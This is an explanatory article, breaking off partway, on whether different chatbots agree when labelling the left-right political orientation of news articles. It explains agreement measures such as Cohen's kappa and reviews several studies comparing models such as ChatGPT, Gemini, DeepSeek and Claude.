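# Agreement between chatbots on the political orientation of news articles

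## What is compared when chatbots label the politics of news articles

The political orientation of a news article is its position on a political scale, usually from left to right, judged from what the article says and how it says it. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, mention that such labels could help news aggregators show a story from several sides and newsrooms check their own output. Labelling by hand is slow and takes expertise, so researchers and ordinary readers now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some studies depend on the models' labels. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, had a single model, GPT-4o, score about 86,000 segments of American television news, then trained a neural network on those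 scores and applied it to 3.4 million more.

Different chatbots can label the same text differently. Take a short invented article:

> **Rent cap passes after six-hour hearing.** The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to limit yearly rent increases to 3 percent. Tenants who had waited all evening to speak broke into applause. "My kids can finish school here," said one, a nurse whose rent rose by a fifth last year. The landlords' association said the cap would discourage repairs and new building. The mayor has until Friday to sign or veto the measure.

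Suppose a reader pastes an article about rent into two chatbots and asks each whether it leans left, centre or right. The first answers "centre" because both sides get a hearing. The second answers "left" because the article reports applause for the tenants, quotes one and mentions a family, but paraphrases the landlords in a single sentence. Both observations are accurate. The answers tell the reader little beyond the fact that the two labels differ on this article. The reader still doesn't know whether the first chatbot would give the same label tomorrow, whether the two would agree on articles about other subjects, or which label a panel of human raters would choose.

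### Three comparisons

To find out more, the reader can run three different tests.

One comparison is between the labels that the same chatbot gives an article on separate runs. Repeat agreement is the degree to which those labels match. The equivalent in medicine is the intra-observer study, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes as one clinician assessing the same patients several times under identical conditions. A chatbot normally picks its words with some randomness, so its label can change on a second run even if the question is the same.

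Researchers can also compare the chatbots with each other, which gives inter-model agreement. Raters can differ in habit as well as in their judgement of a particular case. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Two of them call 6 recordings abnormal and a third calls 12 abnormal. The third doctor may largely agree with the others about which recordings look worse, but have a lower threshold for calling a recording abnormal. Language models can also differ in their thresholds, and much of the dispute over their labels is about how much of their disagreement comes from this.

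The remaining test compares the chatbots with reference labels, which usually come from human raters or from a ratings organisation such as AllSides in the United States. Researchers who use these labels tend not to treat every departure from them as a mistake. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, compared nine models with AllSides labels but treated the labels as a practical reference rather than as the truth, partly because they could not check that their instructions to the models matched the guidance behind the AllSides ratings. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Media Bias Detector*, go further and argue that there is generally no ground truth for the bias of a single article.

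In *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) ask separately whether chatbots agree with one another and whether they match expert assessments. They collected 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries and had four chatbots of the time score each one. The data directly measure agreement between the chatbots. Because no expert had reviewed the individual articles, the scores can be compared with expert opinion only loosely, through each newspaper's general reputation.

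Agreement between chatbots also depends on how consistently each one labels the same article. If a chatbot changes its label on 15 articles in 100 between runs, some of its disagreement with a second chatbot comes from this inconsistency rather than from a difference between the models. Separating the two effects requires repeat runs.

### Reliability and validity

Repeat agreement and inter-model agreement both concern reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models as judges, treats random errors, which make results vary when the same procedure is repeated, as a problem of reliability, and systematic errors, which push results the same way each time, as a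 problem of validity.

A measurement must be reliable to be valid. According to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. One chatbot may have misjudged the rent article, or "leans left" may be too vague, since it could refer to whose policy wins in the story or to who gets the most space to speak. Researchers often leave this kind of vagueness in place. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists had used language models to measure something, and in 29 of them the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.

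Agreement between chatbots does not establish that their labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two chatbots might, for example, label every article about rent control "left", including those that argue against it. They would agree with each other and give the same labels on every run, but the articles opposing rent control would still be mislabeled. More runs, or a third chatbot with the same bias, would not reveal the error, which can be found only by comparing the labels with something outside the models.

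Desai and colleagues point out that agreement with reference labels means little unless the labels are sound, and several of the studies they examined did not report how well their human raters had agreed. A model can also reach the same label as an expert while giving much more weight to tone. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) used 9,830 articles with expert labels from AllSides to estimate how far a warmer tone towards a topic, such as Donald Trump or the Democratic Party, moves an article's label to the right or left. The direction was the same for experts and models on the most partisan topics, but in models without extra training for the task, the effect was roughly two to three times as large as in the expert labels.

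### What the label describes

Orientation is easy to confuse with neighbouring qualities, and a chatbot will answer questions about any of them.

Factual accuracy is separate from political orientation. Every sentence in the rent article could be correct and the article could still lean left through its choice of whom to quote. Wang and colleagues built their tool around the idea that mainstream stories can be accurate and still slanted, because editors choose which facts to report and how to frame them. A report can also get the vote count wrong without leaning either way. Source credibility is a separate matter too, because it concerns the publisher's record, and a partisan magazine may have a better record than a bland website.

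The third is the model's own political leaning, meaning the positions it tends to take when asked about rent control itself. This leaning might affect the labels it gives to other people's writing. Dutta and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with four more models, chosen partly because earlier work had reported different leanings for them. The models' scores differed roughly in line with those reported leanings. Yet all four agreed with human raters about as well as GPT-4o did, and the main findings about the television stations held with each of them. This suggests that a model's leaning can shift its scores while leaving it able to tell which texts are more partisan than others. The texts were transcripts of American television, so the result may not apply to newspaper articles.

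A political label can describe a single article or a whole outlet, such as a newspaper, site or channel. Someone assigns an article-level label after reading the article. Outlet-level labels take much less work to produce, so researchers have often applied an outlet's label to every article it publishes. Baly and colleagues discuss this shortcut under the name "distant supervision".

The harm from this shortcut depends on the material. Of the 34,737 AllSides articles that Baly and colleagues gathered, only 1,080, or 3.11 percent, had a label that differed from their outlet's. Those labels had just three categories, though, and finer measures show more variation within an outlet. Wang and colleagues describe how the *Wall Street Journal* might look neutral overall while leaning Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment. On the scale that Dutta and colleagues used,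 where 0 is strongly liberal, 50 neutral and 100 strongly conservative, two Fox News programmes averaged 84.6 ("Hannity") and 68.1 ("Special Report With Bret Baier"). Baly and colleagues also describe a 2019 competition to detect highly partisan articles, for which the organisers supplied 754,000 articles with outlet-level labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. All the top systems did best when their builders ignored the larger set.

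If the rent article came from a newspaper rated "right" and the reference label only repeats that rating, someone checking the chatbots in the example against the label would count both as wrong, even though it is probably the label that is wrong.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

One article can't show how often two models agree, so suppose the reader gives the same 100 articles to models A and B. The table shows how many articles received each pair of labels, with A's labels in the rows and B's in the columns.

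| | B: left | B: centre | B: right | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: left** | 27 | 6 | 0 | 33 |
| **A: centre** | 4 | 26 | 4 | 34 |
| **A: right** | 0 | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| **Total for B** | 31 | 38 | 31 | 100 |

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of articles to which both models give the same label. These articles lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and total 27 + 26 + 27 = 80 out of 100, so raw agreement is 0.80.

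Some of that would arise by luck. Artstein and Poesio note that two raters who pick among three categories at random, with equal odds, will agree on a third of the items, and that with two categories they will agree on half. A figure of 0.80 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and less impressive still when there are fewer categories to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

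The numerator of kappa is the agreement the models achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is therefore 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when the models agree less often than expected by chance.

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. Model A labels 33 percent of the articles "left" and model B labels 31 percent "left". If the two assigned labels independently, the proportion of articles they both label "left" would be 0.33 × 0.31 = 0.1023. The product is 0.34 × 0.38 = 0.1292 for "centre" and 0.1023 for "right". Chance agreement is the sum of the three, 0.334. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334), or 0.70.

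Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two models disagree on 20 articles, and by chance they would disagree on about 67. Their disagreement is therefore 30 percent of what chance would produce, and 1 − 0.30 gives the same kappa of 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that also allows for more than two raters and for missing labels, is read the same way, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

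In all 20 disagreements in the table, one model chose "centre" and the other chose "left" or "right". Kappa in this basic form leaves that information out because it would count a disagreement between "left" and "right" no more heavily, which is one of several reasons why the choice of coefficient matters. The table also has no reference labels, so the 0.70 describes only how well A and B agree. It would be the same if both were wrong about most of the 80 articles on which they agree.

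Some researchers conclude from figures like these that chatbots contradict one another too much for anyone to trust their labels, and Buscemi and Proverbio's results support this view. Others conclude that models put texts in much the same order from left to right and differ mainly in how they use the scale, which Dutta and colleagues' work supports. A third view, supported by evidence from Kennedy and colleagues, is that even close agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because models can share the same errors.

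## The view that chatbots contradict one another too much to be trusted

The argument for distrust is that several chatbots place the same article in different parts of the political spectrum. They can't all be right, and a reader who consults only one doesn't know whether it is right. Without a way to tell good labels from bad, the reader has no reason to rely on any of them. Part of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't need expert labels, which are scarce and open to dispute, but only evidence that chatbots differ widely when they judge the same text. Buscemi and Proverbio supplied some evidence of this in 2024, in what appears to be the first direct test.

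### The test of May 2024

The researchers started with 152 newspapers and kept 40, mainly those whose websites their software could read and which carried enough articles of a suitable length. The software collected up to 200 links from each homepage and kept the 20 longest web addresses, because short ones usually lead to section pages such as "Sport". From these it took articles of 1,000 to 5,000 characters. The researchers used five articles a day from each newspaper from 9 to 13 May 2024, for a total of 1,000.

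ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Gemini Pro and Gemini Pro 1.5 each scored every article. Buscemi and Proverbio left the models on their default settings, as a journalist or member of the public probably would, and asked for the political position of each article's author as two numbers. One ran from −10 for the economic left to 10 for the economic right, and the other from −10 for libertarian to 10 for authoritarian. The models could not abstain, because the prompt required both numbers "even if you are not fully sure" and allowed no other text.

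The four models used the scales very differently:

| Model | Scores for single articles | Average positions of the 40 newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Spread over much of both scales, tending to the centre-left | Mostly left and libertarian |
| ChatGPT-4 | Overwhelmingly [0, 0] | Almost all near the centre |
| Gemini Pro | Mostly [0, 0] or [−10, −10], with 35 percent at [−10, −10] | All but two left and libertarian |
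| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Many at [0, 0], plus a cluster on the right and authoritarian side | Mostly right and authoritarian |

The contrast between the two Gemini models is the most damaging result because they are successive products of one company. Anyone who switched from the older model to the newer one would have seen most of these newspapers reclassified from left to right, although the articles were the same.

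None of the models' ratings matched the newspapers' reputations either. Buscemi and Proverbio had classed 15 of the 40 newspapers as right or centre-right, 5 as centre, 10 as left or centre-left, and 10 as independent or unknown. They concluded that the results pointed to "inconsistent training or excessive randomness" in the models, and to errors that outsiders would struggle to find in such complex systems. They advised people to choose a tool carefully rather than distrust them all, called for better training, and invited journalists and political scientists to rate the articles. The project also produced a public website, AIRA's *NAV AI*, where readers can enter an article's web address and compare the positions that several open-source models give it.

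The 35 percent figure does not describe the chatbots people use today, and nobody can repeat the test through the companies' ordinary services, because the models tested have been retired or given shutdown dates. Google Cloud's *model versions* page gives April 2025 as the retirement date of Gemini 1.0 Pro, and May and September 2025 for the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

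### What the distributions can prove

The argument for distrust depends on how often models disagree about particular articles. Buscemi and Proverbio instead compared how often each model used each score, the average score it gave each newspaper, and how widely its scores varied within a newspaper. They did not calculate the share of articles to which two models gave the same score, nor kappa or any other agreement coefficient.

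Comparing the distributions of two models' scores can make the models seem to agree more or less than they do. Two models could each label a third of the articles left, a third centre and a third right, yet never give an article the same label. Models with very different distributions could still put the articles in the same order. Suppose one model scores the 350 most left-leaning articles at −10 and the other 650 at 0, while another scores the same 350 at 0 and the rest at 1. They never give an article the same score, but they divide the articles into the same two groups and place the same group further left. This would be a calibration difference, a systematic shift or stretch of one model's scores relative to another's, which a researcher could correct for.

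Suppose another model gives −10 to 350 articles picked at random. Its scores have the same distribution as those of the model that gave −10 to the 350 most left-leaning articles, but they are worthless and cannot be corrected. Buscemi and Proverbio's charts show how often each score occurred, so they would look the same in both cases.

Newspaper averages have a similar weakness. An average of −4 over 25 articles could come from ten articles at −10 and fifteen at 0, with none near −4. Buscemi and Proverbio noticed that Gemini Pro's newspaper averages looked like a broad spread towards the left, but its scores for single articles were mostly split between the centre and the far-left corner.

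The distributions of two models' scores do, however, limit how closely the models can agree. Gemini Pro gave about 350 articles [−10, −10], the far-left corner of the scale, while ChatGPT-4 gave the vast majority [0, 0]. If ChatGPT-4 put hardly any articles in that corner, the two models must have scored roughly 350 articles differently. It is unclear from the study whether they disagreed about which articles were further left or only about what number to give them.

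### Why the models might have differed

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of articles. A long web address suggests that a page is a real article, but not that it is political, and nothing in the procedure kept out match reports, recipes or celebrity news. Because the models couldn't decline to answer, [0, 0] was the only sensible score for a match report. Even a plainly political article, such as a report on a court ruling about abortion, may have no place on the economic scale. Buscemi and Proverbio treated ChatGPT-4's many zeros as a failure to capture the newspapers' range, but an unknown number of them may have been correct.

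Screening the articles for political content first would have helped, but people and models disagree about that too. In *Beyond the Link*, Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025) had two people independently label 1,140 visits to news pages in five countries as political or non-political, and a third person settle the conflicts. The coders differed most over stories about the economy, health and education. Six language models then labelled the articles from their full text. Most matched the human labels well, but Llama 3.1 called noticeably more articles political than people did. Models that disagree about whether a story on hospital waiting lists is political may well disagree about its orientation too.

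A neutral label can also mean two different things. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses "neutral" both for documents with no political content and for political documents with no evident stance. That was reasonable for finding left- and right-leaning documents, but it is a problem in a test of agreement. Two models might both score an article at [0, 0] when one has classified it as a balanced political report and the other as non-political.

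If the sample included many non-political articles, such as recipes and match reports, ChatGPT-4's ratings are easier to defend, but it is harder to justify Gemini Pro placing 35 percent of the sample in the far-left libertarian corner.

Randomness, which Buscemi and Proverbio mention, is another possible cause. They report no repeat runs, so they could not separate it from lasting differences between the models. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) includes an example in which a GPT model received the same article in two separate requests. It labeled the article "Right" when asked for a brief explanation and "Center" when asked for a detailed one. The requests were worded differently, so this was not a pure test of repeat agreement, but someone who saw only the two labels could easily have thought they came from different models.

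Random variation around a stable judgement is unlikely to explain the contrast between the Gemini models, because each newspaper's average covers 25 articles and small random errors would largely cancel out. It could explain much more of the disagreement about single articles, the kind that affects a reader who pastes one article into a chatbot.

The lack of human ratings weakens the last step of the argument. When two models give an article different scores, at least one of them is wrong, if there is a right answer at all, but the other may be right. ChatGPT-4 could have been right nearly every time while the other three were wrong, and the advice to readers would then be to use ChatGPT-4. The newspapers' reputations can't show which model is right. They are relative to national politics, so "centre-right" may mean different positions on a world scale in Argentina and Austria. They also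 describe a whole newspaper and may not fit a given article. Human ratings of even a hundred of the articles would have been a better guide.

The remaining problem is narrower than the paper's conclusion but still serious. For most of the 40 newspapers, Gemini Pro rated the same 25 articles left of center on average, while Gemini Pro 1.5 rated them right of center. Two people who used these chatbots to judge a newspaper in May 2024 could have reached opposite conclusions, and with this prompt neither would have seen any sign of doubt in the answers.

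### Later comparisons

Later researchers have used newer models, but some of these are also due to be retired. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, and each was used in one of the three studies below. None of the studies gives the share of articles on which each pair of models agreed, but two give enough figures to calculate a minimum level of disagreement.

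*Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 and four older language models with human annotators on headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Most of the seven labels recorded whom a text was biased against. The three annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68, then settled their differences by discussion. GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.338 against the settled labels without being shown any examples. No older model got above 0.133.

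Without examples or guidelines, GPT-5 matched the human label on 55.3 percent of 2,961 texts, while BERT, a much smaller model that predates chatbots, matched it on 9.4 percent. GPT-5 therefore gave the human label and BERT gave a different one on at least 45.9 percent of the texts. This large disagreement mostly shows that BERT was bad at the task, and few people would ask BERT about a news article.

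The results for RoBERTa, another of the older models, are more troubling. It matched the human labels on 12.8 percent of texts at first and on 41.9 percent after Banik and colleagues added definitions of the labels, so it must have changed its answer on at least 29 percent of the texts. The kappa for GPT-5 also fell, to 0.09, in a smaller sample where most texts carried the human label "Unbiased" or "Unclear", even though the model matched the human labels 68 percent of the time.

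How much models differ also depends on which ones are compared. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o mini label news articles as left, centre or right. The articles covered elections, race, immigration, LGBT issues and abortion, with between 251 and 4,232 on each topic. The mix of labels differed moderately between the models on all five topics, with a Cramér's V of 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association between model and label) to 1 (complete association).

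The gaps between some pairs were much larger. When Zhang and colleagues compared the kinds of mistake each model made on election articles, V was 0.43 for Qwen and Gemini but only 0.06 for Qwen and DeepSeek. Gemini was the most likely to call left- and right-leaning articles "centre". Whether chatbots seem to agree may therefore depend on which pair a reader compares. Kennedy and colleagues, who did calculate kappa for each pair of models, found that the commercial ones largely agreed, apart from DeepSeek.

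Zhang and colleagues also report that on immigration and LGBT issues GPT-4o mini's mistakes leaned right and Gemini's leaned left. Some of this apparent contradiction may come from how they counted errors. They count a right-leaning article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but don't count a left-leaning article labelled "centre" as a rightward one, so any model that overuses "centre" will seem to err to the left. Their tests also compare totals, so they can't show whether two models went wrong on the same articles.

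The best recent evidence for the view comes from war reporting. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered about 22,000 articles that the *Guardian* and the BBC published between 2020 and 2024 on Russia and Ukraine or on Israel and the Palestinians. They labelled the articles with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT trained to recognise political bias. They ran each article through the two chatbots several times with the randomness setting at zero and kept the most common label, so differences between DeepSeek and Gemini are unlikely to be noise.

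These are the labels for the *Guardian*'s coverage during the Israel–Hamas war, as percentages of articles:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.3 | 21.2 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek | 68.6 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini | 32.9 | 62.2 | 4.9 |

Each model used a different label most often. The table shows that DeepSeek and Gemini can have agreed on "left" for at most 32.9 percent of the articles, "centre" for at most 20.0 percent and "right" for at most 4.9 percent, a total of 57.8 percent. They therefore disagreed on at least 42 percent of the articles, and their kappa was at most about 0.35.

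BERT and DeepSeek also contradicted each other outright on at least 14 percent of the articles. BERT labelled 45.5 percent "right" and DeepSeek labelled 68.6 percent "left", which adds up to 114.1 percent, so some articles must have received both labels. The same calculation can't show outright contradictions between DeepSeek and Gemini, the two actual chatbots, because Gemini used "right" so rarely. Their proven disagreement could consist entirely of articles that one labelled "centre" and the other labelled "left" or "right".

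Models can disagree even about the direction of a change over time. BERT's labels suggest that the *Guardian*'s coverage moved to the right once the Israel–Hamas war began, with "left" falling from 48.4 to 33.3 percent and "right" rising from 32.0 to 45.5 percent. DeepSeek's labels suggest that it moved to the left, with "left" rising from 58.5 to 68.6 percent. A stricter threshold for "left" in one model would not explain this difference, because both models should still have shown a move in the same direction. Gemini's labels also suggest a move to the left, so the two chatbots agreed with each other and differed from BERT, the older classifier.

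Chandra and colleagues deliberately did not define "left", "centre" or "right" for the chatbots, and it is not obvious what a right-wing report on the war in Ukraine would be. They had no human labels to compare with the chatbots' labels, and they accept that a true label may not exist. Some of the articles were not about politics, such as a *Guardian* item whose headline begins "A Russian Sami smokes some fish". BERT and DeepSeek labelled it "left" and Gemini labelled it "centre", and it is hard to say what would make either label wrong.

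All three models nevertheless placed the *Guardian* to the left of the BBC on both wars. Chandra and colleagues converted the labels into a score from −1 (every article labelled "left") to 1 (every article labelled "right"). For the Israel–Hamas war, the *Guardian* and the BBC scored 0.12 and 0.35 with BERT, −0.57 and −0.31 with DeepSeek, and −0.28 and −0.08 with Gemini. The highest and lowest scores for each outlet are more than 0.6 apart, but the gap between the two outlets is 0.20 to 0.26 with every model.

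## The view that chatbots order texts alike but use the scale differently

A more favourable view of chatbots' labels is that most disagreement resembles the three models' disagreement over the *Guardian* and the BBC. On this view, models broadly agree about which of two texts is further left and differ mainly in where they draw the lines between "left", "centre" and "right".

The claim is easier to test as a formula:

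score = shift + stretch × position + error

The position is where the text stands on a scale common to all the models. The shift moves all of one model's scores in the same direction, the stretch spreads them out or squeezes them together, and the error is whatever remains. Two models that differ only in shift and stretch rank texts in the same order, and their scores correlate perfectly, but their labels can still differ. In the invented example below, model B places every article half as far from the midpoint of 50 as model A does. Scores under 40 count as left and scores over 60 as right.

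| Article | A's score | A's label | B's score | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Left | 35 | Left |
| 2 | 36 | Left | 43 | Centre |
| 3 | 50 | Centre | 50 | Centre |
| 4 | 64 | Right | 57 | Centre |
| 5 | 80 | Right | 65 | Right |

The labels match for only three of the five articles, but doubling B's distances from 50 reproduces A's scores exactly. Rescaling cannot correct the error term, so the view holds only if the errors are small compared with the differences in shift and stretch.

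### Television news scored from 0 to 100

The best evidence that differences in scale use are small comes from Dutta and colleagues. GPT-4o scored television transcripts from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative) in segments of about 800 words, or roughly five minutes of airtime. Three trained research assistants independently rated 250 of the segments on an 11-point scale, which the researchers converted to the same range. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It averaged 0.87 between GPT-4o and the assistants and 0.88 among the assistants, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4o did just as well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it was probably not relying on remembered commentary about the programmes.

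The study's four other models scored the same 250 segments. R-squared, the share of the variation in the assistants' average ratings that a model's scores account for, ranged from 0.747 to 0.839 across all five models. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest values, and Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1 had the lowest.

These figures compare each model with people, but two models that both follow the human average this closely must also correlate with each other. The lowest possible correlation between Llama and DeepSeek is about 0.50, which would require their errors to be exact opposites, and the minimum for every other pair is higher. The true correlations are probably much higher than these minimums.

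All five models scored the same 10,000 episodes, but their calibration differed. Grok's scores were more extreme than GPT-4o's at both ends of the scale. Gemini's were closer to the centre than GPT-4o's, as were DeepSeek's, though less so, and Llama's were modestly further left. Dutta and colleagues describe these as mainly differences of scale or dispersion "rather than reversals in relative ordering".

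Every model rated Fox News further from neutral than MSNBC. MSNBC and CNN moved left after the 2016 election and back towards the centre after 2020, while Fox moved right both times. By contrast, the direction of the *Guardian*'s movement had differed between Chandra and colleagues' models.

Some of the study's numbers depend more on the choice of chatbot than its rankings do. Dutta and colleagues treat an episode as partisan if it scores below 40 or above 60. By that rule, GPT-4o's scores classify over 90 percent of Fox episodes as partisan, about 55 percent of MSNBC's and 30 percent of CNN's. A model that scored episodes closer to 50 would tend to give lower percentages for all three networks, even if it ranked every episode in the same order. A model's reported politics are not a safe guide to how it uses the scale. Earlier work had found Llama 4 about as conservative as Grok, yet Llama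 shifted scores to the left and Grok spread them in both directions.

### Why television makes the ordering look easier

The comparison between models used whole episodes, each averaging eight or nine segments, and averaging partly cancels random differences. For example, Dutta and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate GPT-4o, and its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with GPT-4o's on single segments and 0.98 on episodes. Someone who pastes one article into two chatbots is in effect comparing single segments, and should expect less agreement than the models showed on whole episodes.

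The way the researchers chose the 250 segments also raised the correlations, because texts are easier to put in order when many of them are far apart on the scale. They picked a ten-point band of GPT-4o's scores at random, then a topic within it, then a segment, so that the sample covered nearly the whole scale. This was a sensible way to check the model at every level of partisanship, but the mix is unlike the news itself. Of the 86,131 segments that GPT-4o scored, only nine fell in the most liberal band.

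A correlation can fall sharply when scores are less spread out, as a rough calculation shows. Scores spread evenly from 10 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 26 points. If human ratings rise point for point with GPT-4o's scores, apart from random scatter, the study's correlation of 0.92 implies scatter of about 11 points. With the same scatter, the correlation would be only about 0.67 for a set of ordinary articles whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, even though the model would be just as accurate.

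Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, had language models score 899 tweets by members of the US Congress from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), then compared the scores with the average ratings of about 20 people per tweet. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with those averages for the tweets it scored, but only 0.68 among Democrats' tweets and 0.66 among Republicans'. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation fell from 0.76 overall to 0.27 among Democrats' tweets. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects the models' ability to tell the two parties apart. The human averages were also less reliable within each party, but not by enough to explain drops of this size.

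American cable news, like a mixture of Democratic and Republican tweets, spans a wide political range, which makes it easier for models to agree on the order. Fox's median score stayed between 68 and 81 throughout the period, while MSNBC's fell as low as 27. The medians for ABC, CBS and NBC stayed between 49.5 and 50. Many newspaper reports, including the one about the rent cap, are probably closer to the broadcast networks' output than to "Hannity". The results are therefore weak evidence of whether models would agree on the order of twenty such reports.

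Dutta and colleagues also tried GPT-4o on segments that people had labelled liberal, neutral or conservative for an earlier study. The correlation was 0.80. Part of the drop from 0.92 may come from the coarser labels, so it is hard to tell how much comes from harder texts.

### A direct test of ordering

Asking people which of two texts is further left tests the view more directly. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, using arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests debate. They had 22 models score 23,228 arguments from 30 editions, five times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then showed people 934 pairs drawn from 100 of the arguments. Some people picked the more left-wing argument in each pair and others picked the more right-wing one, and both groups could answer "equal".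 The researchers used these choices to rank the arguments, then compared that ranking with the one implied by each model's scores.

Single models agreed with the human ranking at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.52 to 0.80. Even the best models fell short of the human standard of 0.889, which was the agreement between rankings by people who looked for the more left-wing argument and rankings by people who looked for the more right-wing one. Several models reached about 0.85 when Robinson and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both people and models gave clear answers, so the models had difficulty mainly with pairs that people also found unclear.

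The models agreed much less on whether an argument was political at all. They could answer "NA" for an argument with no political content, and their alpha on that choice was 0.485 across 1,000 arguments. People's alpha was lower, at 0.305. On 200 arguments that the researchers selected because the models were unsure, agreement between the models was slightly below chance.

This fits the idea that raters disagree more about where to draw a line on the scale than about which text lies further along it. But the test made agreement on order easier, because human raters had unanimously called all 100 ranked arguments political and the researchers had again spread them across the range of scores. A newspaper article is also harder to place than a single argument, because it may contain several arguments from different sides.

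### Politicians in two encyclopaedias

Calibration differences were much larger when four models judged encyclopaedia articles. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in government with articles on the same politicians in Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favour", with "fully neutral" in the middle.

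All four models gave the same rating to only 23.96 percent of the articles, though this is a much stricter test than agreement between two models. All four ratings were within one point of each other for 88.24 percent of the articles, and alpha was 0.403. Between pairs of models, weighted kappa ranged from 0.363 for Claude and DeepSeek to 0.621 for Claude and Grok.

Claude called 25 percent of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek called 86.9 percent neutral. Both can therefore have chosen "neutral" for at most 25 percent of the articles, and both can have found bias in at most 13.1 percent, the share that DeepSeek did not call neutral. The four models could have all agreed exactly on at most about 38 percent of the articles, even if they had ranked them identically.

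Vlahos and colleagues conclude that the judges largely agreed on the direction of bias but differed in strictness. The share of ratings within one point of each other is weak evidence for this, because a neutral rating is within one point of both "somewhat biased against" and "somewhat biased in favour". Claude's average ratings imply that it used the two "strongly biased" labels for about 8 percent of articles. A judge that rated every article neutral would therefore have been within one point of Claude about 92 percent of the time.

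A better sign of shared ordering is that all four judges, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, rated it as more biased than Wikipedia. On average, Grokipedia was 0.24 points further from neutral than Wikipedia in Claude's ratings and 0.04 points further in Grok's. The paper gives no rank correlations, so it is uncertain how similarly the models ordered individual articles.

The differences in strictness are also more complicated than one shift and one stretch:

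- After allowing for the politicians' ideology, Claude's ratings were more favourable than Mistral's by 0.47 points on Grokipedia articles but by 0.35 on Wikipedia articles. Subtracting a single number from Claude's ratings could not remove both gaps.
- Claude found bias in 75 percent of articles and Grok in 32 percent. Yet their average ratings imply that Grok used the "strongly biased" labels slightly more often. Claude was much readier to see some bias, but no readier to call it strong.

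Vlahos and colleagues also checked whether the ratings depended on their prompt's definition of neutrality, which they had based on Wikipedia's policy. They removed the definition and had the models rate 100 of the article pairs again. The models kept 86.25 percent of their original labels, and 93.8 percent of the new ratings had the same direction as before, counting neutral as a direction.

Some labels may have changed because of ordinary variation between runs, since each model had rated each article only once with the original prompt. Removing the definition was also a mild change, because the shorter prompt still described each label and included balanced treatment of controversies and a neutral tone under "fully neutral".

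Replacing one definition with another can change ratings more than removing a definition. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had people and four models rate 300 news articles under three concepts of political bias. The choice of concept moved the average human rating by at most 0.19 points on a six-point scale, while the largest differences for the models were between 0.37 and 0.76 points.

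The encyclopaedia study has two further limits as evidence about the political orientation of news. It measures favourability towards a person, not a position between left and right, so flattering articles about a socialist minister and a conservative one should receive the same rating. Vlahos and colleagues also had no human ratings, so the study cannot show whether Claude overreported bias or DeepSeek underreported it.

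### What averaging can repair

If models order texts similarly but score them erratically, one remedy is to average many scores. The usual method in this field comes from Le Mens and Gallego, who adapted it from earlier work with human coders. They split a long document into sentences and asked a model to place each one on a scale from 0 to 100, or to answer "NA" if the sentence did not concern the subject. They then averaged the numerical answers to get the document's position.

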